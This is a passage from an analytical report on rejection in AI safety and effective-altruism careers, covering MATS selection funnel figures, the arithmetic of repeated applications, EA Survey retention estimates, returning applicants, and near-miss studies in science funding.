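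Outside AI safety, Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* reports 11 recommended grants from about 40 applications (roughly 28%) to a 2025 call for proposals on effective giving. Funders can accept a larger share of applicants than employers can, partly because a fund with enough money can approve every proposal it likes, while an employer with one vacancy has to turn away the second-best candidate, however good they are.

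### The MATS funnel

The fullest figures for AI safety programs cover MATS 10.0, the summer 2026 cohort. They appear in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of 31 analyses on a website titled *MATS fellow selection* and dated 10 May 2026. The site is anonymous and isn't on MATS's own domain, but it seems to be based on MATS's application files, since it includes details such as scoring weights.

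MATS's own pages support some of the anonymous site's figures. The program page announced 120 fellows for that summer, which fits the site's 126 offers if a few people declined. The advice page for applicants, *How to get into MATS*, puts the share selected at about 4–7%, a range that includes the site's 5.7%. Neither page gives the number of applications, so the total of 2,203 comes only from the anonymous site. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) repeats the 4–7% but cites the MATS page, so it isn't an independent check.

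| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by a mentor group | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

At the first stage, applicants described their background and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. At the second stage, language models graded the remaining applications against written criteria. In the empirical track, which was by far the most popular, research skill made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. The formula multiplied the research skill score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent field and by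 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than half of the 2,077 who got no offer. The first two stages together account for about two-thirds of the rejections, all made before applications reached the mentors. The remaining 804 applicants chose particular mentor groups, which MATS calls streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its own candidates. Of these 804, 285 were not invited to a test or interview, and another 330 took part in that step but were not ranked. Streams ranked another 63 too low for an offer, and MATS put them on a waiting list. These 63 are the clearest near misses, and they number half as many as the people who got offers. The other rejected applicants include some weak ones and perhaps some good ones, but we can't tell them apart from the counts alone.

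The site's tables are more reliable than its commentary. According to the commentary, about 600 people reached the third stage, but the table lists 804. The commentary also describes the theory and computing tracks as easier to get through at most stages than the empirical track, but a smaller share of their applicants received offers. MATS made offers to 107 of 1,683 empirical applicants (6.4%), 36 of 687 in theory (5.2%) and 6 of 277 in computing (2.2%). The rates were 5.4% in technical governance and 3.8% in policy and strategy. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some are counted more than once.

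*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, on the same site, lists completed applications for five cohorts.

| MATS cohort | Applications | Change from the cohort before |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 1,184 | not applicable |
| 7.0 | 878 | down 26% |
| 8.0 | 1,454 | up 66% |
| 9.0 | 1,296 | down 11% |
| 10.0 | 2,210 | up 71% |

The total for cohort 10.0 is two and a half times the total for 7.0 and includes seven duplicates that the funnel leaves out. The page doesn't give offer counts to go with these totals, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for each cohort. MATS's range of 4–7% would mean only 35 to 61 offers in cohort 7.0, so the range may describe recent rounds better than earlier ones. Adding the five totals would overcount people, because anyone who reapplied after a rejection is counted once in each cohort they applied to.

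One reason for the jump may be that applying got easier. In a January forum post, MATS (2026) announced that it had shortened the general application to one or two hours, and encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet all its criteria. One applicant to an earlier round had spent four hours on the general form. Public interest in AI was also growing, and nobody has separated the two effects. The site's education figures do not show whether the additional applicants were weaker, because its categories for cohort 10.0 cover only three-quarters of the pool.

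In that round, MATS rejected nearly twice as many people as the estimated 1,100 who worked full-time in AI safety in 2025. Other programs may have different rejection rates. *How to get into MATS* recommends several of them, including SPAR and ARENA, as preparation for MATS, so a rejected applicant usually has other places to apply.

### What happens after twenty applications

If each application has an independent 5% chance of success, 36% of people who submit 20 applications would get nothing (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). At a 2% chance, close to CEA's figure, 67% would get nothing.

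| Applications sent | No offer at 2% each | No offer at 5% each | No offer at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 12% |
| 50 | 36% | 8% | 1% |

At these odds, a year like EA applicant's is ordinary. If 1,000 people sent 20 applications apiece, each with a 5% chance of success, about 360 of them would get no offers, even if every employer judged fairly and nobody had misled them. At 2%, a person would need to send 35 applications for a better than even chance of at least one offer. Advice to keep trying, which is sound at 10%, is much less comforting at 2%.

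In practice, however, an applicant's chances are not independent, because the same strengths and weaknesses go into every application and some obstacles apply at more than one employer. In the 2018 Open Philanthropy round, about 40% of all applicants and 30% of the 58 best performers would have needed a visa to work in the United States, and Muehlhauser wrote that visas were fairly difficult to get at the time. An applicant who missed out on one American job for that reason would probably miss out on the next one too. A first placement may also improve the odds of a second, since the anonymous MATS site found that references from AI safety organisations were the strongest kind of reference in selection.

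If some applicants have better chances than others, more people can end up with no offer even though the average offer rate is the same. Suppose half the applicants have a 9% chance with each application and half have a 1% chance, so the average is 5%. After 20 applications, 15% of the first group and 82% of the second have no offer. That is 48% overall, compared with 36% if everyone had a 5% chance, because many of the offers go to stronger applicants who already have one.

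In the same example, applicants who don't know which group they are in should estimate their chance at 5% before applying. After 20 rejections, there is about an 84% chance that they belong to the weaker group, and their best estimate for the next application falls to a little over 2%. Applying less at that point may be sensible, but it may also be a mistake, since about a sixth of the people in that position have a 9% chance every time. They can't tell from a form letter which group they are in. The example also assumes that their chances stay the same, but people gain experience and funders change their standards, as the Long-Term Future Fund did.

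### Low offer rates without discouragement

An offer rate is the share of applications that succeed, so it can fall even when the same number of people find jobs. Imagine 100 vacancies and 500 job seekers, each of whom can take one job. If everyone applies for five jobs, each vacancy draws 25 applications and the offer rate is 4%. If everyone applies for 20, each vacancy draws 100 applications and the rate is 1%. In both cases, 100 people find work, but in the second each person spends more time applying and receives more rejections.

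When there is only one job, the offer rate is one divided by the number of applicants, so it depends on advertising as much as on standards. When CEA hired a product manager in early 2021, it received 52 applications. A later opening for a product manager appeared on job boards outside the movement and drew 113. The offer rate would have halved, though the hiring standard had not really changed. A CEA staff member thought the person hired the first time would have been a top candidate the second time.

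Careless and automated applications also lower the acceptance rate, though perhaps by less than people assume. Selectors judged 10% of applications clearly unsuitable at MATS's first screen, and 19% at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023–24. Excluding them raises the MATS acceptance rate only from 5.7% to 6.3%. Even if 800 of the 1,200 applications for the Open Philanthropy job were worthless, as one commenter guessed, one hire from the other 400 would be a rate of 0.25%.

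Language models make it easier to apply in bulk, and selectors have started to respond. MATS forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a form or test allows it, and may disqualify those who do. The anonymous site found that applications with more machine-written text, as measured by a detection tool, tended to do worse with reviewers.

CEA compared its hiring for a product manager with data from Ashby, a recruiting platform, on the same job at technology companies. Of CEA's 52 applicants, 28 had a screening interview, 20 did a trial task, seven had an interview with the people operations team, two did a work trial and one got the job. CEA hired 2% of its applicants, while the technology companies hired 4%. Among people who reached the late interviews, CEA hired one in seven and the technology companies hired one in five. CEA concluded that it might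 be slightly more selective than those companies.

The commenter who had corrected the 2.4% thought this understated the gap. Technology companies made offers to 8% or 9% of applicants, and about half of those offers led to a hire. CEA made an offer to one candidate, 1.9% of its applicants, who accepted. Candidates accepted every offer that CEA made for its core roles, which the commenter took as a sign that they had few good alternatives. It could also mean that they particularly wanted to work there. A CEA staff member replied that none of the final candidates had ever held the title of product manager, so the pool was probably less experienced than the one at technology companies. The commenter was right that CEA's offer rate was much lower, but a single vacancy is weak evidence of how high an employer's standards are.

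A closer comparison for MATS is the data science fellowship DSSG (2019), which also ran in the summer and had no connection with effective altruism. It typically received 600 to 1,000 applications for 24 to 40 places, or about 4%, slightly below MATS's 5.7%. If low offer rates were enough to drive people out of a field, they should also have driven people out of data science for social good, but the rates alone cannot show whether this happened.

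Another commenter on the CEA analysis suggested measuring "unemployment" within effective altruism, meaning the number of people who would prefer a job at one of the movement's organisations but do not have one. If 50 people have a skill and only five jobs require it, 45 will miss out however many applications each sends.

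## How many people leave effective altruism, and is rejection a reason?

Offer rates show how many applicants miss out on a job or a place, but nobody has directly counted how many then give up. The nearest substitutes are estimates of attrition (the share of people who leave over a stated period) and retention (the share who stay) for effective altruism as a whole. Most of these rely on the EA Survey, a voluntary questionnaire that members have filled in every year or two since 2014. The estimates include people who left for any reason, so they give a rough upper limit on how many members rejection could have driven out.

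### How many members stay

Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, estimated retention over four to five years in three ways and got about 60%, 16% and 74%.

The 60% comes from comparing respondents to the 2014 and 2018 surveys. According to *More empirical data on value drift* (Todd 2020), about 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and 885 respondents in 2018 reported that they had joined in 2014 or earlier. The second number is 59% of the first.

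The 59% figure equals true retention only if the survey reached the same share of involved early members in both years. Suppose it reached 40% of them in 2014 but only 30% of those still involved in 2018. True retention would then be 59% × 40/30, or 79%. If it reached 50% of those still involved in 2018, true retention would be 47%. Nobody knows the actual shares, because there is no list of members. Wildeford pointed out that people who joined early but skipped the early surveys could answer the 2018 one and hide some of the losses. A reader replied that people also tire of a repeated questionnaire, which would make retention look lower than it is.

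The 16% comes from matching encrypted email addresses. Of the people who gave an address in 2015 and identified as effective altruists, 16% used the same address in the 2017 survey and 15% in the 2018 survey. Wildeford's conclusion describes this as retention after four to five years, but the matching covers only two or three. The figure barely fell between 2017 and 2018, which is odd if it measures people steadily leaving. More likely it mostly reflects who takes every survey and keeps the same address, and Wildeford trusted this estimate least. Later matching also found few people, with 27% of 2017 respondents reappearing a year later and only about 23% of the roughly 3,200 traceable 2022 respondents reappearing in the 2024 survey.

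The 74% comes from the Giving What We Can pledge. In 2014 the organisation reported that 1.7% of members left each year and another 4.7% went silent, which meant it had heard nothing from them for two years. It estimated that 5.8% stopped donating each year. At that rate, 74% would remain after five years (0.942^5 ≈ 0.74) and 79% after four, the period of the survey comparison.

Wildeford thought the 74% was probably too high because it extrapolates one year's rate over five years. The pledge also takes a lot of money but very little time, so someone can keep donating for years after losing touch with the movement, and an active member may never have pledged. The pledge data do weaken one objection to the survey figures, a reader's suggestion that people had only stopped filling in the questionnaire, not given up on effective altruism. That would not explain why Giving What We Can also lost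 touch with members, who only had to answer a simple request for confirmation.

### Highly engaged members

Todd, who worked at 80,000 Hours, collected several smaller samples in 2020. He counted people as having dropped out only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on anything it commonly considers high-impact. This definition suits the study of rejected applicants better than the EA Survey comparison, which counts people as lost if they stop taking the survey, even if they still do high-impact work.

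| Group | People | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances of one member who gave about half their income, or did something equivalent | 16 | 5 years | about 2 (12.5%) |
| CEA's team in 2011, including volunteers | 17 | 9 years | 3 (18%) |
| Everyone listed for a CEA retreat in 2014 | 69 | 6 years | about 10 (14%) |
| Staff at that retreat | 14 | 6 years | 0 |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 (4%) |
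| People with the career changes 80,000 Hours rated highest | about 27 | about 2 years | 0 |
| EA Survey respondents in 2014 | about 1,500 | 4 years | about 40% |

The samples are small, and colleagues judged from memory and their own records who was still involved, but the results point the same way. At the retreat, 20% of the non-speakers had dropped out, compared with 4% of the speakers. Todd estimated that over five years about 10% of the 500 or so most engaged and socially connected members would reduce their involvement, as would 20% of the top 2,000 or so. He guessed 30% for people who liked the movement but had few ties to it, and 40% for pledge members with no other involvement. He did not consider any of these numbers especially robust.

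In 2021, CEA separately checked 129 people who had attended an online conference the year before and had described themselves as working for an EA organisation. Automatic matching found 70% of them using CEA's events, forum or other services in 2021. Staff looked up the other 39 by hand and found that only about six seemed to have left their employer without starting another EA job. That is annual retention of about 95%, close to the rate implied by Todd's 20% loss over five years. Most of the people the automatic matching missed had not left, so matching alone can badly overstate how many people leave.

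Neither set of figures can show that rejection is harmless, because both mostly cover people who were accepted. In 2020, 20 of the 24 speakers and 12 of the 14 staff from the retreat were working at EA organisations. Todd expected social ties to be the most important factor in whether people stay, and a job provides many. But the people who get jobs may also be the most dedicated, and might have stayed anyway. None of these samples identifies similar people who applied and were rejected.

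### Barriers and falling interest in 2019

In the 2019 EA Survey, 43% of 1,934 respondents reported that their interest in effective altruism had risen over the previous year, and 18% that it had fallen. Among those who explained a fall, the most common reasons were being too busy (18%), disagreeing about which causes to prioritise (12%) and feeling that they had little more to gain from involvement (10%). Failure to find a job was not among the leading reasons, though the analysts assigned each answer to a single theme, even when the person had mentioned several.

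Jobs came up much more often in a question about barriers to becoming more involved, which 1,756 people answered and which let them tick several options. The most common choice was "Not enough job opportunities that seemed like a good fit for me". Having no close friends in the movement came second, and "Too hard to get an EA job" came third, chosen by about a quarter of respondents. The report's summary gives 29% and 23% for the two job options, while its body gives 32% and 26%, with no explanation for the difference.

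Even so, it is unclear whether they took "EA job" to mean a job at an EA organisation or any job that does a lot of good. The analysts found that 36% of the people who planned to work at an EA nonprofit chose this barrier, compared with 20% of everyone else. But about half of those who chose it weren't planning to work at one. Some may have dropped that plan because the jobs were so hard to get, or may have meant jobs in government or academia.

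These answers don't show why people leave, since everyone who gave them was still involved enough to take a long survey about the movement. Highly engaged members were more likely than others to tick "Too hard to get an EA job", yet the other evidence suggests that they are the least likely to drop out, so reporting a barrier doesn't necessarily mean someone will leave. Among the 412 people who wrote in some other barrier, the most common were lack of time (29%) and personal problems (24%).

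### Why acquaintances left

In the same survey, 27% of 1,553 respondents said they knew someone who had been engaged in effective altruism but no longer was. These 421 people then thought of one such person who might have been a good fit for the movement and ticked, from a fixed list, any reasons why that person had lost interest.

| Reason | Share of the 421 |
|---|---|
| Lack of interest in the ideas, or of motivation | 31% |
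| Bad experiences with other effective altruists | 30% |
| Lack of concrete opportunities to put effective altruism into practice in their lives | 28% |
| Lack of friends or a community interested in it | 25% |
| Change in life circumstances | 21% |

Some of the cases in the 28% probably involved a failed job search, but the list had no option for being turned down for a job. The wording also fits a student with no money to donate, someone whose profession seemed unconnected to the movement's causes, and someone who lived far from any local group. The analysts mentioned too few EA jobs as one possible meaning and a shortage of specific activities as another.

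There is some weak evidence that respondents who cited a lack of opportunities did not mostly mean rejection. People who try hardest to get EA jobs tend to be highly engaged, so if the answer mostly meant rejection, it should have been more common for highly engaged leavers. Respondents were more likely to blame bad experiences or a change in circumstances when the person who left had been at the highest level of engagement, but the analysts reported no such difference for lack of opportunities. The themes they listed from 99 written comments included lack of time, politics, personal problems and wanting a career other than a high-impact one, but not failed applications.

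If 40% of members leave over four years, and 28% of leavers lacked opportunities, then about 11% of members leave in that time with lack of opportunity as one reason. If one in three of those cases involved rejection, which is only a guess, just under 4% of members would leave with rejection as part of the reason. Some leavers who were rejected may have given other reasons, such as a bad experience with other effective altruists after an unpleasant hiring process, or a loss of motivation after repeated rejection.

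### What group organisers told CEA

In 2021 CEA spoke to about 20 people who had watched others leave, and West summarised the conversations in *Retention in EA*. Colleagues and other interviewees had recommended them for their knowledge of the subject, and most ran local groups outside universities. West recorded the reasons they gave, unprompted, for people leaving.

| Reason | Interviewees who gave it |
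|---|---|
| Cannot find a way to contribute | 11 |
| Poor cultural fit, disagreement over causes or personal conflict | 9 |
| A big life event, such as moving or having a child | 7 |
| Burnout or poor mental health | 5 |

Several of them added that people rarely leave for a single reason. One thought that personal conflict almost always contributed when a heavily engaged member left.

"Cannot find a way to contribute" is as ambiguous as the survey's "concrete opportunities". A commenter asked whether it meant failing to get a job at an EA organisation, and suggested that some of those people had gone on to useful careers elsewhere. West replied that he and most of his interviewees would not count such people as having left. He did think that some people had left because they were a poor fit for a few well-known career paths and wrongly concluded that the movement had no place for them. That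 is discouragement in the strict sense, but a person could reach the same conclusion without being rejected, just by reading a list of recommended careers.

The interviewees' suggestions for helping people contribute only partly concerned jobs. They proposed volunteer work, internships, and encouraging people to donate from a high salary or to advocate for the movement's ideas at ordinary employers. Separately, they urged EA organisations to improve their hiring and firing practices so that bad experiences would not drive people out, and to rely less on candidates they already knew or whom someone they trusted had vetted.

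David Moss, who analyses the EA Survey, wrote in the comments that the interviews' open questions were an advantage, since the fixed options in the 2019 survey probably skewed the answers somewhat. But he doubted that people thought to know about retention were representative, or that anyone knew much about it. The organisers were also reporting other people's reasons for leaving, and a member who is disappointed about a job may tell the organiser that they are busy.

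### Later surveys and FTX

*EA Survey 2020*, by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that analyses the survey, replaced most of these questions with different ones, many of them requested by CEA. About a quarter of respondents described in their own words what limited their impact. The most common answer was money, followed by the lack of a professional network. Lack of job opportunities was less common, as were poor mental health, lack of time and the need for a mentor. When asked what had harmed their involvement, 57.5% of respondents chose none of the listed factors, 13% chose personal contacts and 10% chose 80,000 Hours. These answers do not show whether the 10% disliked its careers advice, its priorities or something else.

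The survey was much shorter by 2022, and neither the 2022 nor the 2024 report on the community includes reasons for leaving or results on job barriers, so the 2019 figures cannot be compared with later ones. Sleegers and Moss report in *EA Survey 2022* that 84% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, 11% thought the chances were about even and 5% thought they probably would not. In 2024 the figures were 86%, 9% and 5%. These forecasts are more optimistic than Wildeford's 60%, which is unsurprising because they come only from people who had stayed.

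Todd warned in 2020 that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal, and that many people might leave when one came. One came in late 2022, when FTX collapsed. About a month later, around half of the respondents in Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* said it had given them concerns about the movement's leaders, central organisations or norms. Satisfaction with the community fell only a little, from an average of 7.26 on a ten-point scale in the 2020 EA Survey to 6.95 among people who completed the 2022 survey after the collapse.

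Satisfaction was lower again, at 6.77, in a follow-up survey of 398 people in December 2023 and early January 2024. Over the previous year, 39% of respondents had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. Only 4% had stopped working on EA projects altogether, while 31% still promoted the movement's ideas but had stopped calling them "EA". Satisfaction was higher, at 7.11, in the 2024 EA Survey, but the two surveys recruited people differently.

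In the follow-up, 304 people also wrote why they were dissatisfied. The analysts sorted their answers under eight headings, and the reasons most often rated very important were the movement's choice of causes (22%), its leadership (20%) and its record on diversity and inclusion (19%). FTX itself was a very important reason for 13%. Hiring was not one of the headings, though complaints about it could have gone under elitism, which included a focus on certain universities. Rejection would probably have had its own heading if it were a leading source of unhappiness among people who remained.

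The collapse of FTX in late 2022 cannot explain the earlier evidence, which includes the 60% estimate, the 2019 answers about jobs, West's interviews and the first wave of rejection stories. For later years, its effect is much harder to separate from that of poor job prospects, because the collapse also reduced the money for jobs and grants. To separate the two, researchers would need to ask members before and after the collapse whether they had applied unsuccessfully for jobs or grants, and then find out which of them left.

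### The people whom surveys miss

The analysts acknowledge in nearly every report that people who have left rarely answer a survey of members. This affects the reported reasons as much as the estimated rates, since few people who left in 2018 because of rejection would have taken the 2019 survey and selected "Too hard to get an EA job".

Asking respondents about acquaintances who left partly avoids the problem but introduces another bias. Of the respondents who knew more than ten effective altruists well enough to ask a favour, 72% knew someone who had left, compared with 2% of those who knew nobody that well. Most of the second-hand reasons therefore concern people known to well-connected members. A newcomer who read some articles, applied for fellowships from a town with no local group and then gave up may have known nobody in the movement. This method is especially likely to miss such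 people, who are central to the claim about discouraged applicants.

Overall growth does not show how many people leave either, since a movement can grow while losing many people. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25% more people engaged with CEA's programs in 2025. The 2024 EA Survey had about 2,100 respondents, roughly 40% fewer than in 2022, which could reflect a smaller community, less successful advertising of the survey, or both.

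### Leaving effective altruism and leaving AI safety

Someone can leave effective altruism and keep working on AI safety. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company who stopped attending EA events after FTX would count as lost in the survey comparison. Others give up on AI safety after several rejections but keep donating to charity and filling in the EA Survey.

In the 2024 survey, people who gave AI risk a high priority were about as likely to expect to stay in effective altruism as people who gave it a moderate one. However, the priority rating measures what people think the movement should work on, and most people who care about AI risk have never applied for a job in the field.

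*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* analyzed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI, and preliminarily found that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. This is the closest thing to a retention figure for the field. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship and may still have been looking for a permanent job. The remaining 20% could include people who tried to stay and could not, but the published summary gives no reasons.

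That analysis covers only people whom the fellowships accepted. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* combined survey data from several organisations to find out what prevents people from becoming AI safety researchers. It concerns people who have not yet entered the field, and does not measure how many have given up. No published survey appears to follow rejected AI safety applicants and record whether they left the field, so the movement-wide figures are at best a rough guide to how many of them leave.

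## What do rejected applicants do next?

The closest thing to direct evidence of what people do after an AI safety program rejects them comes from MATS, which asks on its application form whether people have applied before. Attrition figures for the whole movement are a poor guide to this.

### Returning applicants at MATS

Of the 2,200 people who answered that question in the summer 2026 round, 567 (26%) had applied to an earlier cohort. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, an analysis on the anonymous website about MATS selection, compares them with the 1,633 first-time applicants by counting how many in each group were ranked by at least one set of mentors, the last step before an offer.

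| Group | People | Ranked | Share ranked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, returning | 567 | 86 | 15.2% | 12.5–18.4% |
| All applicants, first-time | 1,633 | 102 | 6.2% | 5.2–7.5% |
| Last stage, empirical track, returning | 278 | 72 | 25.9% | 21.1–31.4% |
| Last stage, empirical track, first-time | 513 | 75 | 14.6% | 11.8–17.9% |

Overall, mentors ranked returning applicants about 2.4 times as often as first-timers. At the last stage, they still ranked returning applicants about 1.8 times as often, and the two groups' intervals don't overlap. That is a larger ratio than the 1.6 for getting as far as the last-stage group in the table, which 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-timers did. The table therefore doesn't support the site's claims that most of the overall gap arises in the earlier stages and that mentors did not see the two groups very differently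 at the last one.

In the whole pool, returning applicants had a clearly higher average automated score than other applicants (1.93 against 1.51). At the last stage the averages were almost the same (2.51 against 2.44), yet mentors still preferred the returning applicants. The mentors must have been responding to something that the score mostly did not measure, perhaps better answers to the mentors' own questions, stronger references or earlier contact with a mentor, but the data do not show which.

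The last-stage figures also don't match. The comparison includes 791 empirical applicants at that stage and the site's MATS funnel lists 638, though both count 147 people ranked. If the 153 extra people were all first-timers included by mistake, removing them would lower the ratio from 1.8 to about 1.2. If they came from both groups in proportion, the ratio would stay the same.

### Improvement or self-selection

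Returning applicants may do better because they learned something between rounds, or because the people who return are the ones who came close last time. Having seen the form before may also give them a smaller advantage. The site lists all three explanations, but its data can't distinguish between them, because the form asked only whether people had applied before, not which cohort they had applied to, how far they got or even whether they were rejected.

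Self-selection could raise the success rate of reapplicants even if nobody improved. Suppose, as an invented example, that a round rejects 1,000 people. Two hundred of them are strong and have a 20% chance that mentors will rank them next time, and the other 800 have a 3% chance. If everyone reapplied, mentors would rank 6.4% of them. If only half of the strong people and 5% of the others reapplied, mentors would rank 15.1% of the 140 returning applicants. The remaining 860 people would never reapply, including 100 of the strong ones.

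The same 15% would appear if all 1,000 people reapplied after a year of study that had raised everyone's chances to 15%. The MATS figures are therefore consistent with either a program that loses half of its best rejected applicants or one that loses nobody.

Two other things make the returning applicants' results more impressive, though they don't settle the question. The best first-time applicants get in and rarely need to apply again, so the rejected applicants should be weaker than average. Entry has also become harder. According to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, written by someone at MATS, the program accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Someone who narrowly missed a place in 2022 and reapplied in 2026 with the same record would have been much further from the cut-off.

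Comparing each person's scores from one round to the next would help show whether returning applicants have improved. MATS couldn't do this before 2026 because each mentor group reviewed its own applicants and there was no common scale. The summer 2026 round was the first with central scoring, so later rounds can make the comparison. The site recommends recording which cohort people return from and whether mentors ranked them then. The data would also show how good the people who didn't return had been, which bears more directly on whether the field is losing capable people.

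### Why the number of returners is not a drop-out rate

The four rounds before summer 2026 drew 4,812 completed applications, according to MATS's cohort totals on the same site. Dividing 567 by that total gives 12%, but for several reasons this does not mean that the other 88% gave up.

The 4,812 are applications, not people. If about a quarter came from repeat applicants, as in summer 2026, some 1,200 are from people already counted. The total also includes everyone MATS admitted, perhaps 200 to 340 people at an offer rate of 4–7%, and few of them had reason to apply again. Others found useful work elsewhere, so they were displaced rather than discouraged. Some people will return in a later round, because MATS runs up to three a year and they may have had exams in the spring of 2026. Some of the 567 may have first applied before the earliest of the four rounds.

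If all 567 had instead applied to the round immediately before, which drew 1,296 applications, the return rate would be 44%. The true rate lies somewhere between 12% and 44%, but narrowing that range would require knowing when people applied. Neither figure separates people who became discouraged from people who got what they wanted elsewhere.

### People who got in after a rejection

Individual cases show that a rejection need not be final. One member of the autumn 2026 MATS cohort applied to nine MATS mentor groups after two other fellowships, Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship, had turned them down. Eight of the groups rejected them, and the ninth, from OpenAI's safety team, made an offer after a 25-minute interview. The applicant had studied mathematics and computer science and written papers in mathematics and automated planning, but had no machine learning experience on their CV.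 They scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, which they believed put them near the bottom of the range, and had more or less given up hope when the invitation came.

If the ninth group had also refused, this applicant would have started the master's degree in machine learning they had already arranged at Carnegie Mellon. They had applied to MATS because it was a faster way into AI safety than the degree. A ninth rejection would probably have delayed their entry into the field by a year or two rather than kept them out.

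The recruiter at Ambitious Impact who spent over 100 hours on 16 applications also reported that its incubation program had rejected many of its eventual charity founders in an earlier round. The recruiter's manager described a less hopeful pattern, in which an applicant is good enough to pass the early stages everywhere but has one weakness that leads every employer to reject them late. Typical weaknesses are a lack of full-time work experience, a hint of being difficult to work with, or an unreadable CV. For these people, sending more applications only means doing more work tests. One candidate was rejected after the final interview for the incubation program, partly for lack of start-up experience. In the feedback call, the candidate mentioned having run a small start-up, which had not come up in the CV or the interview.

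Some recruiters have been through long job searches themselves. In July 2025, staff from GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, CEA and Ambitious Impact answered questions on the EA Forum in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs*. GiveWell's Calum Richards had applied for about 80 jobs over several months. Dee Kathuria of Open Philanthropy had needed five months, more than 20 applications and about 100 hours. Kathuria burnt out halfway through and volunteered for a while.

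Somebody asked Kathuria and Richards when a person should give up. Kathuria's rule was to change direction or stop after about 100 hours without signs of progress, adjusting that number for savings and motivation. Being rejected at later and later stages counted as progress. Richards thought that more people apply too little than too much, and argued that an applicant learns almost nothing from 20 rejections if each application has a 1% chance of success. Richards also said that some rejections are misunderstandings. One organisation had rejected Richards for showing too little commitment to effective altruism, but the application hadn't mentioned nearly a decade of involvement.

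This is sensible advice for somebody with a real chance, but it comes from people whose searches ended well. The panel includes nobody who applied 80 times and never got a job, and such a person might have given different advice. The person asking wanted to know whether to go on, and the recruiters could not tell them whether their chance was 1% or close to zero.

### Near misses in science funding

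Researchers have studied rejection more rigorously in science, where many funders score proposals and pay for those above a cut-off. These programs are large enough for researchers to compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, while a single fellowship cohort is too small.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this method to the main Dutch grant program for young scientists. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.) They compared recent PhDs who had narrowly won a €250,000 grant with those who had narrowly missed one, and tracked who later applied for and won the next, mid-career grant. Of the narrow winners, 59% applied and 26% won, compared with 40% and 10% of the near misses. After eight years the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants. They were also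 more likely to have become full professors (28% against 19%).

The near misses had decided not to compete. They were no more likely than the winners to have left academia or moved abroad. The first grant also produced no visible increase in publications or citations that might have explained why the winners did better afterwards.

The same figures show why MATS needs a comparison group. Sixty per cent of the near misses never applied for the next grant, but neither did 41% of the narrow winners. The 60% is therefore not a discouragement rate. The decision can account for only the difference of 19 percentage points, and part of that may come from the winners' extra money, time and confidence. Bol and colleagues attribute the gap to both discouragement and a lack of resources.

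Near misses applying less often than winners accounts for an estimated 30% to 50% of the later funding gap, assuming that the people who didn't apply were as good as those who did. Among those who applied, 44% of the winners and 25% of the near misses got the mid-career grant. If the near misses had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their own rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing roughly 30% of the gap. If their additional applications had succeeded at the winners' rate, that share would be about half.

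*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) made a similar comparison at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Between 1990 and 2005, 561 junior scientists narrowly won a major research grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average, and 623 narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. Most of the gap appeared within a year, when 11.2% fewer of the near misses than of the narrow winners were still active.

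Disappearing from the NIH system means neither applying for nor receiving another NIH grant, which can happen without leaving science. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people with PhDs who leave science tend to work for large employers that pay well, so some of those who disappeared probably moved into other work.

The near misses who remained active did better than the narrow winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. To test whether this was only because weaker people had dropped out, Wang and colleagues removed the least successful narrow winners until the same share of each group remained. The near misses still outperformed them, and the researchers concluded that failure probably made some people better.

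That conclusion has held up less well. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication led by Vincent Traag at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), covered 109,624 applications to 14 programs run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Traag's team offers a simpler explanation. If unsuccessful applicants return only when their research is going well, while successful ones return regardless, the returning unsuccessful applicants will look better even if failure taught them nothing. Removing the weakest winners from the comparison doesn't fix this, because too few outstanding winners remain to match them. A peer reviewer of the replication noted that the benefit from failure seemed to come from only one funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

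This problem, which also affects the MATS figures, is a reason not to treat the returning applicants' 15% as proof that rejection helps people.

The discouraging effect of rejection replicated better, though it was smaller than in the Dutch data. For a typical applicant, the replication's model predicted that 36% of funded scientists and 29% of unfunded ones would apply again within five years. Among applicants close to the cut-off, 20% of early winners and 18% of near misses later won another grant, compared with 26% and 10% in the Netherlands. The researchers found no sign that reviewers favoured past winners, who got more money later mainly because they applied more often. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that an early grant brought more research income later but, overall, no other difference in academic output.

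### Do these findings apply to AI safety?

They show that even scientists who have spent years on their careers can stop competing after one narrow failure. This makes it plausible that some rejected AI safety applicants stop too. But the two groups differ, and some of the differences could make AI safety applicants more likely to stop than scientists, while others could make them less likely.

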